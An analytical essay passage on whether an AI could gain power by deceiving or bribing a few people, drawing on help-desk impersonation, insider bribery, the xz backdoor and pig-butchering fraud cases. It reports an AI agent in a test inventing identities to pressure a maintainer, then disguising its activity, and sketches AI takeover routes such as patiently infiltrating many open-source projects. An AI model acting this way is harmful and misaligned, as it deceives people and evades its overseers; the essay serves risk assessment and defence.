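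According to CPO Magazine, Cognizant replied that Clorox's security was inept and that Cognizant had done the limited help-desk work it was hired for. Only $49 million of the claim covers direct repair costs, and a company suing for damages has an incentive to make its losses look large. Whoever wins, the people who decided whether to trust the caller worked for Cognizant, not for Clorox, which had to stop its factories.

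In April 2025 intruders got into the British retailer Marks & Spencer, reportedly by impersonating someone to a contractor. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and estimated that the attack would cost it around £300 million before insurance. *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) reports that police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 that July over this attack and others on Harrods and the Co-op. Scattered Spider is a loose group of English-speaking hackers known for impersonating employees to help desks, and Krebs also links it to the attack on MGM.

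More is known about how two of the group's members attacked Transport for London (TfL) in 2024, because they pleaded guilty. The two teenagers got partial login details from criminal marketplaces and then tried to have the second login check reset. This took several attempts, according to *'Selfish Bravado' Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (Poireault, 2026). A refusal set them back very little, since they could try again.

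The hackers gained the highest level of access to Transport for London's (TfL's) systems and left more than 140 of them inoperable, according to IBTimes UK's *Scattered Spider Teen Hackers Who Threatened to 'Nuke' TfL Access Jailed* (2026). Trains and buses kept running, but disabled passengers couldn't book the buses reserved for them, and more than 27,000 employees had to reset their passwords in person. The attack cost TfL £29 million in losses and recovery, and TfL estimated that it lost another £10 million in income.

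The National Crime Agency estimated that the British economy could have lost up to £56 billion if the pair had shut down the transport network. That is roughly a tenth of London's annual output, so the agency presumably assumed a very long shutdown, though the intruders had access for only about three days.

### When the help desk is a chatbot

In 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts through a help desk run by an AI assistant instead of human staff. Meta, Instagram's owner, used the assistant to help people who were locked out. Attackers asked it to link other people's accounts to new email addresses, and it sent those addresses the codes needed to reset the passwords, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Some attackers posted pro-Iranian messages from the Obama White House's old account. Others took short account names that could allegedly be resold for more than half a million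 dollars in total.

The breach affected 20,225 people between 17 April and 31 May, according to a notice from the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026). A story that fools one worker at a human help desk may not fool the next. A bot is likely to make the same mistake for everyone who asks in the same way, so an attacker who finds a trick can repeat it thousands of times. But Meta could end all the attacks at once by disabling the tool.

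Meta disputes that anyone fooled the bot. It says the assistant worked as intended and a bug in separate code was at fault, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026). If so, an assistant that was harder to fool might not have helped, and we can learn little from the case about how easily people can manipulate AI systems. A second login check did help, since the hackers themselves said the trick failed on any account that had one.

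The attackers at Twitter and TfL were young men with time to spare, so this case doesn't show what an AI could do as the caller. An AI could ring thousands of help desks at once, in any accent, at any hour. To find out how often it would succeed, companies could hire testers to ring their help desks with the same story, some using an AI voice and others their own. They could then count how many testers got a reset and how many calls the staff reported.

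### Damage and takings

| Case | Who was deceived | Access gained | Attackers' takings | Victim's loss | Recovery | Arrests and sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Four employees | Tools for managing users' accounts | About $118,000 | Not known | Most locked accounts back in two days; staff tools restricted for longer | Sentences of three and five years |
| Clorox, 2023 | A contractor's help desk, allegedly | Company network | Not known | $380 million claimed | Weeks of manual orders | Not known |
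| MGM, 2023 | Help desk, reportedly | Hotel and casino systems | None known | About $100 million | Occupancy recovered the next month | Suspects arrested |
| Caesars, 2023 | A contractor, reportedly | Customer data | About $15 million, reportedly | At least the ransom | No disruption to customers | Not known |
| TfL, 2024 | Whoever reset the login check | Highest level, over 140 systems disabled | None known | £39 million | Some staff at home for a month | Five and a half years each for two people |
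| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | A contractor, reportedly | Company network | Not disclosed | About £300 million, estimated | Online orders back in six weeks | Four arrests |
| Instagram, 2026 | A support bot | Users' accounts | Not known | Not known | Tool disabled after discovery | Not known |

In most of these cases, the victims lost far more than the attackers are known to have gained. One reason is that companies do some of the damage themselves to get rid of an intruder. Clorox shut down its own systems, and Twitter temporarily stopped many users from tweeting. Another reason is that extortionists do damage to get paid, and the victim may refuse to pay. Caesars seems to have paid, and its loss may be fairly close to the attackers' gain.

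Small takings from single intrusions can also add up over a campaign. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) reports that US prosecutors allege members of the group carried out 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. That averages nearly $1 million per intrusion, and the total is large for a loose group of young people. An AI that made as much could rent a lot of computing power.

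An AI that wanted to disrupt or threaten its opponents would care more about the damage. A few people's mistakes stopped factories and online sales for weeks, which counts against sceptics who expect a deceived employee to do only limited harm. But none of these attackers kept control of anything for long after the victims noticed. The companies still had their buildings, staff and backups, and customers came back.

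Several of the attackers also went to prison. The teenager who led the Twitter attack got three years in a juvenile facility, according to Axios' *Mastermind behind Twitter cryptocurrency hack sentenced to three years* (2021). Joseph O'Connor got five years for his part in it and for other crimes, including the theft of $784,000 from a cryptocurrency company. A Florida member of Scattered Spider got ten years.

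This is less comforting than it sounds, because the threat of prison didn't deter the TfL pair and would deter an AI even less. They received their sentences 22 months after the attack, and the authorities knew both of them before it. One had a criminal record from the age of 14. Police had warned the other in 2023 and offered him training on computer misuse law, which he declined.

They were also careless. Poireault reports that they streamed some of the attack to a live audience, and the judge thought they had acted partly out of "selfish bravado". An AI with no wish to show off could avoid streaming its attack.

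It would still need somewhere to keep the money. O'Connor got other people to open accounts for him, including two men he had met playing Call of Duty, one of whom did it for £30. The men uploaded their identity documents and let O'Connor control the accounts. He found willing helpers for very little money, as the few-people argument would predict. But police traced the accounts, and in 2025 the High Court ordered the recovery of about £4.1 million in cryptocurrency from them.

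### Whether a patient attacker would have gained more

The Twitter attackers arguably wasted a great opportunity. The tools would have let them take over any user's account, according to the DFS report quoted in IT World Canada's *Twitter slammed by U.S. regulator over bitcoin scam*. They could speak as a former president or the head of a large company, and they used this to run a crude scam that many people recognised at once.

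A cleverer attacker might have made money from a false announcement. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American shares lost more than $100 billion before recovering within minutes. Someone who had bet on a fall could have made far more than $118,000. But regulators look closely at anyone who makes a well-timed bet before a hoax, and the attacker would have needed a trading account in somebody's name.

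The DFS worried more about elections. Cooley cites its figure that 71% of Americans on Twitter got news there. A false message from a candidate's account on the morning of a close election might change the result, even if the candidate denied it within the hour. That would matter much more than a bitcoin scam, but the attacker would have helped somebody else win office, with no hold over the winner.

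Patience might have been most useful for gathering secrets. Private messages can reveal whom a politician trusts or what an executive is hiding, and an AI could use that to blackmail them or to choose its next target. But the Twitter attackers got into 45 of the accounts by resetting the password. An active user would notice fairly soon that the old password no longer worked, so the attackers could hardly have read Obama's messages for a year this way.

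Waiting also gives defenders more time. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of noticing an intruder each day. An intruder who finishes in one day has a 95% chance of escaping notice, but one who stays for thirty days has only a 21% chance. At Twitter, employees had already reported some of the calls, so waiting may have been even riskier there.

The Instagram case suggests that the daily risk of discovery can also be very low. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May, the day instructions began to spread on Telegram. Attackers could apparently use the flaw for six weeks, and might have had longer if others hadn't advertised it and vandalised famous accounts.

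So a patient attacker at Twitter would probably have gained considerably more than $118,000, though not control of the company or its users. I can't be more precise because the best-known intrusions are a biased sample. Extortionists have to tell their victims about the intrusion, but an intruder who only read messages for six months might never have appeared in a table like the one above. Nor would the many callers whom help desks turned away.

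### How to make one deceived person worth little

More than 1,000 Twitter employees could use the internal tools, according to the DFS report quoted in The Chain Bulletin's *New York DFS Reveals Twitter Cybersecurity Issues*. If each had a 1% chance of being deceived by a phone call, and the attackers called all of them, the chance of deceiving at least one would be over 99.99%. If only 20 employees had access, it would be about 18%.

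A company could also require two employees to approve any change to an important account. This helps little if 1,000 people have the tools, because about ten of them would fall for the call and the intruder would almost certainly get the two logins it needed. If only twenty people have the tools, the chance of getting two logins is 1.7%.

The rule works better if the computer picks the second approver at random. At a company with 1,000 employees, an intruder who controlled ten of their logins would then have about a 1% chance that one of those logins was picked. The other 99% of the time, a real employee would see a strange request to change Barack Obama's email address, and might report it. These figures assume that people fall for the call independently and that the second approver reads the request, though someone who approves fifty requests a day may stop reading them.

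Delays and limits on account resets would help too. If a change of email address took effect only after a day, and the system notified the owner at the old address, most of the Twitter victims could have objected before the scam began. A tool that let each employee reset only a few accounts an hour would have made it harder to hijack dozens in an afternoon. However, the delay would also make a user who really had lost her account wait a day to get it back.

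The help desk needs a way to identify callers that doesn't depend on what they know. It can ring back on a number already on file, ask the employee's manager to confirm the request, or require the employee to come to the office, as TfL did with all its staff after the attack. A security key that works only with the real login page would have stopped the callers who targeted Twitter, but it doesn't help if the help desk will replace it for anyone with a plausible story. At Clorox and TfL, the intruders got the second login check reset.

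A surgeon who is locked out of her account can't wait while somebody finds her manager to confirm who she is, so the hospital could give her a temporary login that opens patients' records but not the system that manages everyone's passwords. Companies could handle most password resets this way and keep the slowest checks for the few people whose accounts can change other people's accounts. They would also have to restrict what ordinary staff can look up, since the first deceived employee at Twitter gave the attackers little except information.

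These limits would work against a bribed employee as well as a deceived one, though not against an AI that found a flaw in the software enforcing them. Their main drawback is slowing down honest people every day to prevent something that rarely happens. After the attack, Twitter restricted the tools to fewer employees and warned users that it would be slower to deal with their problems.

Many companies will probably decide that this isn't worth it until an intruder has hurt them. Even MGM, which lost about $100 million, didn't expect the attack to affect its annual results much. The DFS recommended that a dedicated regulator stress test the largest social media companies, as regulators already do with big banks. Such a test could include calling the help desk and trying to deceive whoever answers.

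## Insiders who are paid and maintainers who are pressured

The four Twitter employees thought they were dealing with their own IT department. Other people have given outsiders access to a system because somebody paid them, or because a stranger made himself so useful that they came to rely on him.

### The price of a login

C&M Software connects Brazilian banks and lenders to PIX, the country's instant payment system. In March 2025 a stranger approached one of its IT workers outside a bar in São Paulo. According to the security company Bitdefender, the stranger already knew a lot about the worker's job, and the worker allegedly sold his login details for about $925. Two weeks later the hackers offered him another $1,850 to help enter commands in C&M's systems. They then took almost $100 million in one night.

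Police put the payments at 15,000 reais in all (Paganini, 2025, *IT Worker arrested for selling access in $100M PIX cyber heist*). The size of the theft is less certain. LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, gives early estimates from 400 million to 3 billion reais, or about 27,000 to 200,000 times the bribe. One victim, BMP, told police that it alone had lost 541 million reais, about 36,000 times the bribe.

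Greig reports in *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft* that the authorities froze 270 million reais of the stolen money. The rest of BMP's loss is still about 18,000 times the bribe.

The price was so low because it depended on what one employee would accept rather than on what his access was worth. He may not have known how much the hackers could steal, and he could hardly have sought other offers.

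However, this ratio comes from a bribe that worked and was later discovered. Suppose the hackers had approached 50 employees to find one who agreed, and had spent $5,000 on each. They would have spent $250,000, and the theft would have been worth about 400 times that instead of 36,000 times. They could easily have afforded this, but if each of the 49 who refused had a 10% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that nobody reported it would be only 0.6%. Approaching people at many different companies would help, since each report might warn only one employer, but the central bank had approved only eight companies to make this kind of connection.

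The C&M ratio shows how much a bribe can yield, but it is weak evidence of the average yield, because nobody knows how many employees sold logins that turned out to be useless, or sold good ones without anyone finding out.

### Coinbase's support agents

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' personal data. The breach affected 69,461 customers, according to Engadget's *Extortionists bribed Coinbase employees to give them customer data*. The agents did not hand over passwords or money, but the criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency.

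The criminals also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. Coinbase expected the breach to cost it $180 million to $400 million, Fortune (2025) reported. Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) lists $307 million in related expenses for that quarter, including repayments to customers and legal costs.

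Much of what is known about the bribes comes from lawyers suing TaskUs, a company that provided support staff to Coinbase. They allege that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. The newsletter writer Molly White reports that the agents earned less than $5,000 a year, so one photograph was worth about two weeks' pay.

CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K* reports that the lawyers estimate the bribes at $500,000 or more. By that estimate, Coinbase's expenses were about 600 times the bribes. But $500,000 would pay for only 2,500 photographs at $200 each, and the lawyers also allege that one worker's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. If each customer's data had cost $200, the bribes for the data on that phone alone would have been $2 million, and the ratio would fall to about 150.

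Knowing how many agents accepted an offer would be more useful. TaskUs says it found only two employees who stole data. The lawyers allege that team leaders took part, and that TaskUs fired 226 people at its centre in Indore, India, because it couldn't identify everyone involved (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). Two out of 226 would be just under 1%, but we can't calculate a compliance rate from either account because nobody has published how many agents received an offer.

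The lawyers also allege that one employee and an accomplice recruited their colleagues. If so, the outsiders had to recruit only the first one or two people. A colleague is more likely than a stranger to know who needs money and who would keep quiet.

### A reporter who refused

Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, also got an offer in July 2025, a few days after news of the arrest in Brazil. *'You'll never need to work again'* describes the messages he received from a man who claimed to recruit for Medusa, a group that breaks into organisations and demands ransoms. The man offered Tidy 15% of any ransom for access to his work computer, then raised it to 25%, whereas the C&M worker had received about 0.003% of BMP's loss.

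Tidy asked a senior editor for advice and played along for three days. When he stalled, the hackers flooded his phone with requests to approve a login, a trick that works if the victim taps "accept" by mistake or to make the requests stop. He called the BBC's security team, which cut off his access to all BBC systems. The hackers apologised, told him the deal was still open, and disappeared when he didn't answer.

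They had apparently chosen the wrong person anyway, because they assumed Tidy had high-level access to the BBC's systems and he had none. Even a persuader who picks his targets by hand can therefore end up with a low useful-position share, q.

Tidy's refusal doesn't show how an ordinary employee would respond, since reporting on criminals is his job. The recruiter told him, "You'd be surprised at the number of employees who would provide us access", but a recruiter had reason to say this whether or not it was true. Employers could find out more by sending staff fake bribe offers, as they already send fake phishing emails, and counting how many people report them. Staff would probably resent this much more than a phishing test disguised as a vacation policy, so it seems better to start with an anonymous survey asking staff whether they have received a real offer.

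### Two years of useful work

Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils, a free file-compression program that many versions of Linux include, and described it as "an unpaid hobby project". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how he lost control of it without being bribed.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small code improvements to Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils. From April 2022, other strangers complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow. He replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. One of them said he was sorry, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of the year, Jia Tan could change the code directly. The attacker probably invented the complainers, whose email addresses had no history elsewhere on the internet.

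Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) describes this as social engineering of "the lone unpaid engineer" in charge. It is hard to tell how much the complaints contributed, because Collin had already written in May, before the harshest messages arrived, that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Any tired volunteer would want help from someone who had done good work for months, and Jia Tan's early contributions still look harmless. Collin was wrong about Jia Tan's purpose, but he had sensible reasons to trust him. A persuasion ceiling would have given Collin little protection, because the attacker relied mainly on being helpful.

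In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in xz that would have let an attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. A few weeks later Andres Freund, a developer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that logins on some of his systems were using too much processing power. With the backdoor installed, an attempted login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March. Freund (2024) notes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that most Linux distributions had not yet adopted the affected versions.

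The attacker had spent about 28 months preparing a backdoor that lasted five weeks. Freund's curiosity about a half-second delay, which was easy to ignore, mattered a great deal, but other things could also have spoiled the plan. The backdoor had been causing errors on other people's systems, and Jia Tan had to publish a misleading fix for them. Another developer had proposed a change to a different program that would have stopped the backdoor from working, apparently without knowing that it existed. A more carefully written backdoor might have reached far more servers before anyone investigated.

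### Two hours and about twenty dollars

In September 2025 an attacker got similar access without the years of work. Josh Junon maintained several popular packages on npm, a public library of code that programmers build into websites and other software. He fell for a phishing email that seemed to come from npm, and the attacker used his account to publish altered versions of his packages.

Those packages had more than two billion downloads a week, according to the United Nations University. The altered versions were available for only about two hours, but the security company Wiz found the malicious code in roughly 10% of cloud environments (*Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack*).

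The code tried to divert cryptocurrency payments. The founder of the Security Alliance called the attack a "generational fumble". The group estimated that it earned the attacker about five cents' worth of one currency and $20 of another, according to the news site The Defiant.

The attacker got his code into a vast number of systems by deceiving one maintainer, but to make money he needed people to send cryptocurrency through an affected website before anyone removed the code. Different code might have gained him much more. Microsoft describes another attack, on more than 400 npm packages, in which the code stole login details and used them to spread. The number of systems an attacker reaches, human or AI, is therefore a poor guide to what the attacker gains.

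### An AI agent tries to pressure a maintainer

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge for AI agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent acted against real people or organisations without the testers' authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

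In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent researched the maintainers of an open-source project, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of noticing unusual data leaving its systems, and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

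The false identities resemble those in the xz case, but all of this happened within four days, so the agent had no long record of useful work to earn the maintainer's trust. Maintainers had also had two years to learn from what happened to Collin. A single refusal is consistent with almost any compliance rate, so it doesn't show that maintainers usually resist.

The number of runs is also easy to misread, because the runs were not independent. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs with unauthorised actions. AISI tested it in 43 runs, so it took such actions in about one in five. But most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

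The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions led them to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. Some agents still went beyond the task when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood it was dealing with the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

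Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of an AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because agents from several developers have now taken useful routes that nobody authorised.

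Mitchell is right that this agent was trying to finish its assignment, and nothing in AISI's account suggests a wider plan to gain power. But the agent deceived a maintainer without anyone suggesting it, because the maintainer was an obstacle to its goal. An AI with a more dangerous goal could reason the same way. The agent's uncertainty about whether the world was real matters for judging its motives, but it would not have made the code any safer to accept.

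### Who makes a good target

These cases suggest that an AI looking for one person to work through could choose someone much more obscure than the head of an AI company, who is a common example. Such people have access out of proportion to their pay or the help they get. Collin lacked a chief executive's money, lawyers and security team, and strangers on a mailing list told him he was doing a bad job. An AI could also find people like him easily, because open-source maintainers work in public and anyone can write to them.

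Patience would be much easier for an AI than it was for whoever was behind Jia Tan. If an AI spent two years helping 200 overworked maintainers at once, with a 1.5% chance of winning control from each, it would again be very likely to succeed at least once. But if one of the 200 helpers were exposed, other maintainers would start checking theirs, and contributions from copies of one model might be similar enough to reveal the rest.

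Bribery suits an AI less well, at least at first. The C&M hackers had someone who could hand over cash outside a bar. Medusa's recruiter worked entirely online, but he promised a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000, when Tidy asked why he should trust the offer. An AI would need that money before it could bribe its first insider. A bribed employee also knows that he has done something wrong and can tell the police about it, as the C&M worker did after his arrest. Collin didn't know there was a plot, so he couldn't have reported it while it was under way.

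Requiring two people to approve important changes protects an open-source project less than it protects a company, because anyone can join under several names, and at xz the second maintainer was the attacker. An AI could invent supporters with less effort than a human can, and give each of them years of plausible activity. Projects could insist on meeting anyone who wants permission to publish code, but they would lose some honest volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous, and a maintainer as tired as Collin may have few others to choose from.

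## What romance and investment fraud takes from a small number of victims

Jia Tan spent more than two years earning one man's trust. Romance and investment fraudsters spend weeks or months on each victim, but they work on thousands of people at once.

The fraud often begins with a text message apparently sent to the wrong number, or with a stranger on a dating app. If the recipient replies, the stranger is friendly and asks about their job, family and hobbies. The two exchange messages every day for weeks. The stranger occasionally mentions making money from cryptocurrency, and eventually offers to show the victim how. The victim deposits a small sum on a fake trading website, sees invented profits and withdraws some of the money without difficulty. Larger deposits follow, sometimes with borrowed money. When the victim tries to withdraw everything, the website's operators demand taxes and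 fees first. Once the victim has paid these or has no money left, the stranger disappears.

Most people never get past the first message, and the fraudsters reject some of those who do. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in these scams. One said that workers had to learn a target's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that their team then decided whether to continue. The fraudsters drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. They use conversation to screen out unpromising people, where Herley's scammers used an absurd story.

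Nobody knows how many people receive the first message, so the compliance rate is a guess. Suppose 200 million Americans got at least one in 2025. The FBI received 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud that year, which would be about one for every 3,200 people approached. Many victims never complain, but even if the true rate were ten times as high, more than 99% of the people approached would have lost nothing.

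A limit on persuasion does little to protect the other victims, because scammers don't ask for their life savings at the start. By the time a victim sends $100,000, he has seen his balance rise and has had some money back, which is better evidence than most honest investments offer in their first month. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people that they were victims of this kind of fraud, and 78% had not known. They thought they were making money, so the scammers didn't have to persuade them to act against their own interests.

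### The average loss and the typical one

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses from all internet crime came to $20.9 billion, and investment fraud made up the largest share. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps separate figures, and Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives those for one quarter of 2025.

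| Fraud | Complaints with FBI, or people reporting losses to FTC | Reported losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment (FBI, 2025) | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Romance (FBI, 2025) | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Romance (FTC, July to September 2025) | 11,200 | $398 million | $35,500 |

In the FTC's quarter, the average loss was 16 times the median of $2,218, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical victim loses. Half of the 11,200 people lost $2,218 or less, which adds up to at most about $12 million. The other half lost at least 97% of the money. Most of the money therefore comes from a minority of the few people who fall for a romance fraud.

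The FTC (2026) reports romance scam losses of $1.48 billion in 2025. (Its post prints "million", but losses had passed $1.16 billion by September.) It also gives a per-person loss of $2,020, which must be the median. If it were the average, more than 700,000 people would have lost money, and the FTC received only 55,604 complaints about romance scams in the first nine months. Fraud.org's *New Report* found a higher median, $15,000, for "friendship and sweetheart scams", perhaps because people who lose more are more likely to look for somewhere else to complain.

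Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to all kinds of fraud in 2025, and an FTC official attributed the recent growth in losses partly to a sharp rise in people losing $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Investment scams made up $7.9 billion of that total, The Daily Hodl (2026) reported. These figures shouldn't be added to the FBI's, since one person can complain to both agencies.

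The FBI's 2025 report was also the first to count complaints involving AI separately. There were 22,364, with losses of more than $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud made up $632 million of this and romance fraud only $19 million. The count depends on what victims noticed, and the FBI thinks many don't realise how far AI was involved. Some may also blame AI for a message that a person wrote. The $893 million is therefore better evidence that fraudsters use AI than of how much AI adds to their takings.

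### A victim who ran a bank

Shan Hanes was chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas. Between May and July 2023 he sent $47.1 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency wallet in 11 transfers, according to *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024), a notice from the Federal Reserve's inspector general. He thought he was investing. An FBI agent quoted by Banking Dive said Hanes's plan to get rich quick was really a "pig butchering scheme", the common name for this fraud.

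The bank failed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, absorbed the $47.1 million loss, and the bank's investors lost another $9 million, according to the FDIC's inspector general. Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement and got more than 24 years in prison. The FBI later recovered about $8 million, the Department of Justice reported.

This one victim was worth as much to the fraudsters as about 400 average complainants. They may have picked him out, since fraud workers ask about a target's job early on, but they didn't need to, because a fraudster who approaches enough strangers will occasionally reach somebody important. The United States has roughly 4,500 insured banks, so about one adult in 60,000 runs one. If bank chiefs were as likely as anyone else to fall for investment fraud, about one of the 72,984 complaints the FBI received in a year would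 come from a bank chief.

But a deceived bank chief would normally lose only his own savings. Hanes was also willing to steal, and people who are both gullible and dishonest enough must be much rarer than people who are only gullible. An AI that needed a particular bank could not count on its chief executive being both.

The fraudsters also never controlled the bank. For about two months they could get its chief executive to send them money, and then the bank failed. A more patient deceiver might have preferred to keep it open and use it to move money for years. But Hanes expected a profit and would eventually have asked for it, and it is hard to keep deceiving someone once he asks for the fortune he was promised.

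### AI agents as friends

Almost all the work in this fraud is conversation, so AI could do much of it. Gressel and colleagues mapped one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of whom worked on finding and befriending targets. The other 13% handled the money, the technology, the management and the final stage, when the victim makes large deposits.

Their interviews, which ran from 2022 to 2025, covered 115 low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 more senior people, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. They also spoke to five victims. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. None described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than an AI model. Managers also kept the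 final stage for their most skilled people, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could do the befriending alone. They asked volunteers to text with two strangers for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. One stranger was a person and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent made small typing errors, waited before answering and went offline at night. Both strangers followed a plan based on fraudsters' playbooks, without the romance. On the seventh day, each tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app.

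Twenty-two people finished the week. The AI persuaded 46% of them to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18%. In questionnaires afterwards, the volunteers also reported trusting the AI more. Some had wondered whether it was an AI, but almost all of them decided that it was human.

With 22 people, those percentages amount to about ten installations against four. A gap that large would arise by chance between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people installed both apps, so it isn't strong evidence that AI is better than people at this. The comparison wasn't quite fair either. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and some people may have had more use for the first. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal jobs, whereas a real fraudster has months of practice and may be beaten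 for missing a quota.

The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which may explain much of the result. The AI kept asking about their lives and tried to restart the conversation when they went quiet. One volunteer called it "a very good listener".

The experiment also left out the two points at which most real targets escape. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, whereas most people ignore a stranger's first message, and nobody risked any money. Ten of the 32 people who began the study dropped out, and if we count them as refusals, the AI's success rate falls to about 31%. Even that would be remarkable for a real fraudster, and the AI models in the study were much weaker than those of late 2026. The trial is fairly good evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, which is the part of the fraud that now takes most of the labour.

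Safeguards did little to prevent this fraud. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a human, using the same instructions for each. When asked in various ways whether they were AIs, the models denied it every time. None of three commercial content filters identified the fraud in 250 invented conversations, because a fraudster who hasn't yet mentioned money sounds like a friend. A filter that followed the whole relationship might detect when a new friend started giving investment advice, but only if one company had access to all the messages.

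### What the money bought

One former worker told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake trading website costs a little over $200. Labour, buildings and protection cost far more. The researchers identified over 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, some purpose-built and others in old casinos or blocks of flats. Each compound houses several fraud businesses and provides them with offices, dormitories and food. Its managers also arrange protection from the local authorities. Many of the workers came for what they thought were ordinary jobs and could not leave.

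The largest case so far concerns Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with businesses in more than 30 countries. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged its founder, Chen Zhi, with running forced-labour scam compounds that stole billions of dollars. The Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* alleges that Chen and his executives bribed officials and used political influence in several countries to keep the police away. Chen had also been an official adviser to two Cambodian prime ministers. The money allegedly also paid for yachts, private jets and a Picasso, luxuries that an AI presumably would not need.

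The US government took control of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, in what it called its largest forfeiture action ever. That figure doesn't measure how much the compounds earned. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reports that a hacker apparently stole these coins in 2020 and that they lay untouched until 2024. At 2020 prices they were worth less than $4 billion, so most of the $15 billion comes from the rise in bitcoin's price. Prosecutors say money from fraud paid for the computers that produced the coins, but some of the frauds they describe in most detail happened after 2020, so those can't have contributed.

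Prince Group denies everything and accuses the US government of inventing a story to keep the money. Some of the evidence is poor. ICIJ found that a photograph in the indictment, supposedly showing the group's violence, came from a Mongolian website's article about a man who got stuck in a garden chair. This doesn't clear Chen, because the case also rests on ledgers and other records that prosecutors say he kept, but no court had tested those when ICIJ reported. By then the coins' value had fallen to about $9 billion, and the Justice Department had rejected many victims' claims to them.

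Chen lost his protection soon after he was charged. Cambodia detained him and sent him to China in January 2026. *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities formally arrested him on 6 July and have since added a charge of intentional injury, which could carry the death penalty. Cambodia has also extradited an associate, Liu Ren, and closed some scam centres. More than 1,400 Indonesians then asked their embassy for help to leave. The Star's *Unmasked* (2026) reports that Chen's alleged co-conspirators held large assets in Singapore.

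### Whether the protection was worth much

People who think a few victims can pay for real power could point to Prince Group, which had operated since about 2015. If the charges are true, money from strangers abroad let it spend roughly ten years building compounds, imprisoning workers and enriching officials. A walled compound protected by bribed officials is about the closest thing today to the safe headquarters that Karnofsky's AIs would need, and ten years would be plenty of time for an AI to use it.

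A sceptic could reply that Chen's protection lasted only while no powerful government cared enough to act. He had money, lawyers and friends in office, yet he was in custody about three months after the United States and Britain imposed sanctions. Cambodian officials could profit from him while most of the harm fell on foreigners, but they had much less reason to protect him once he caused them trouble with Washington and Beijing.

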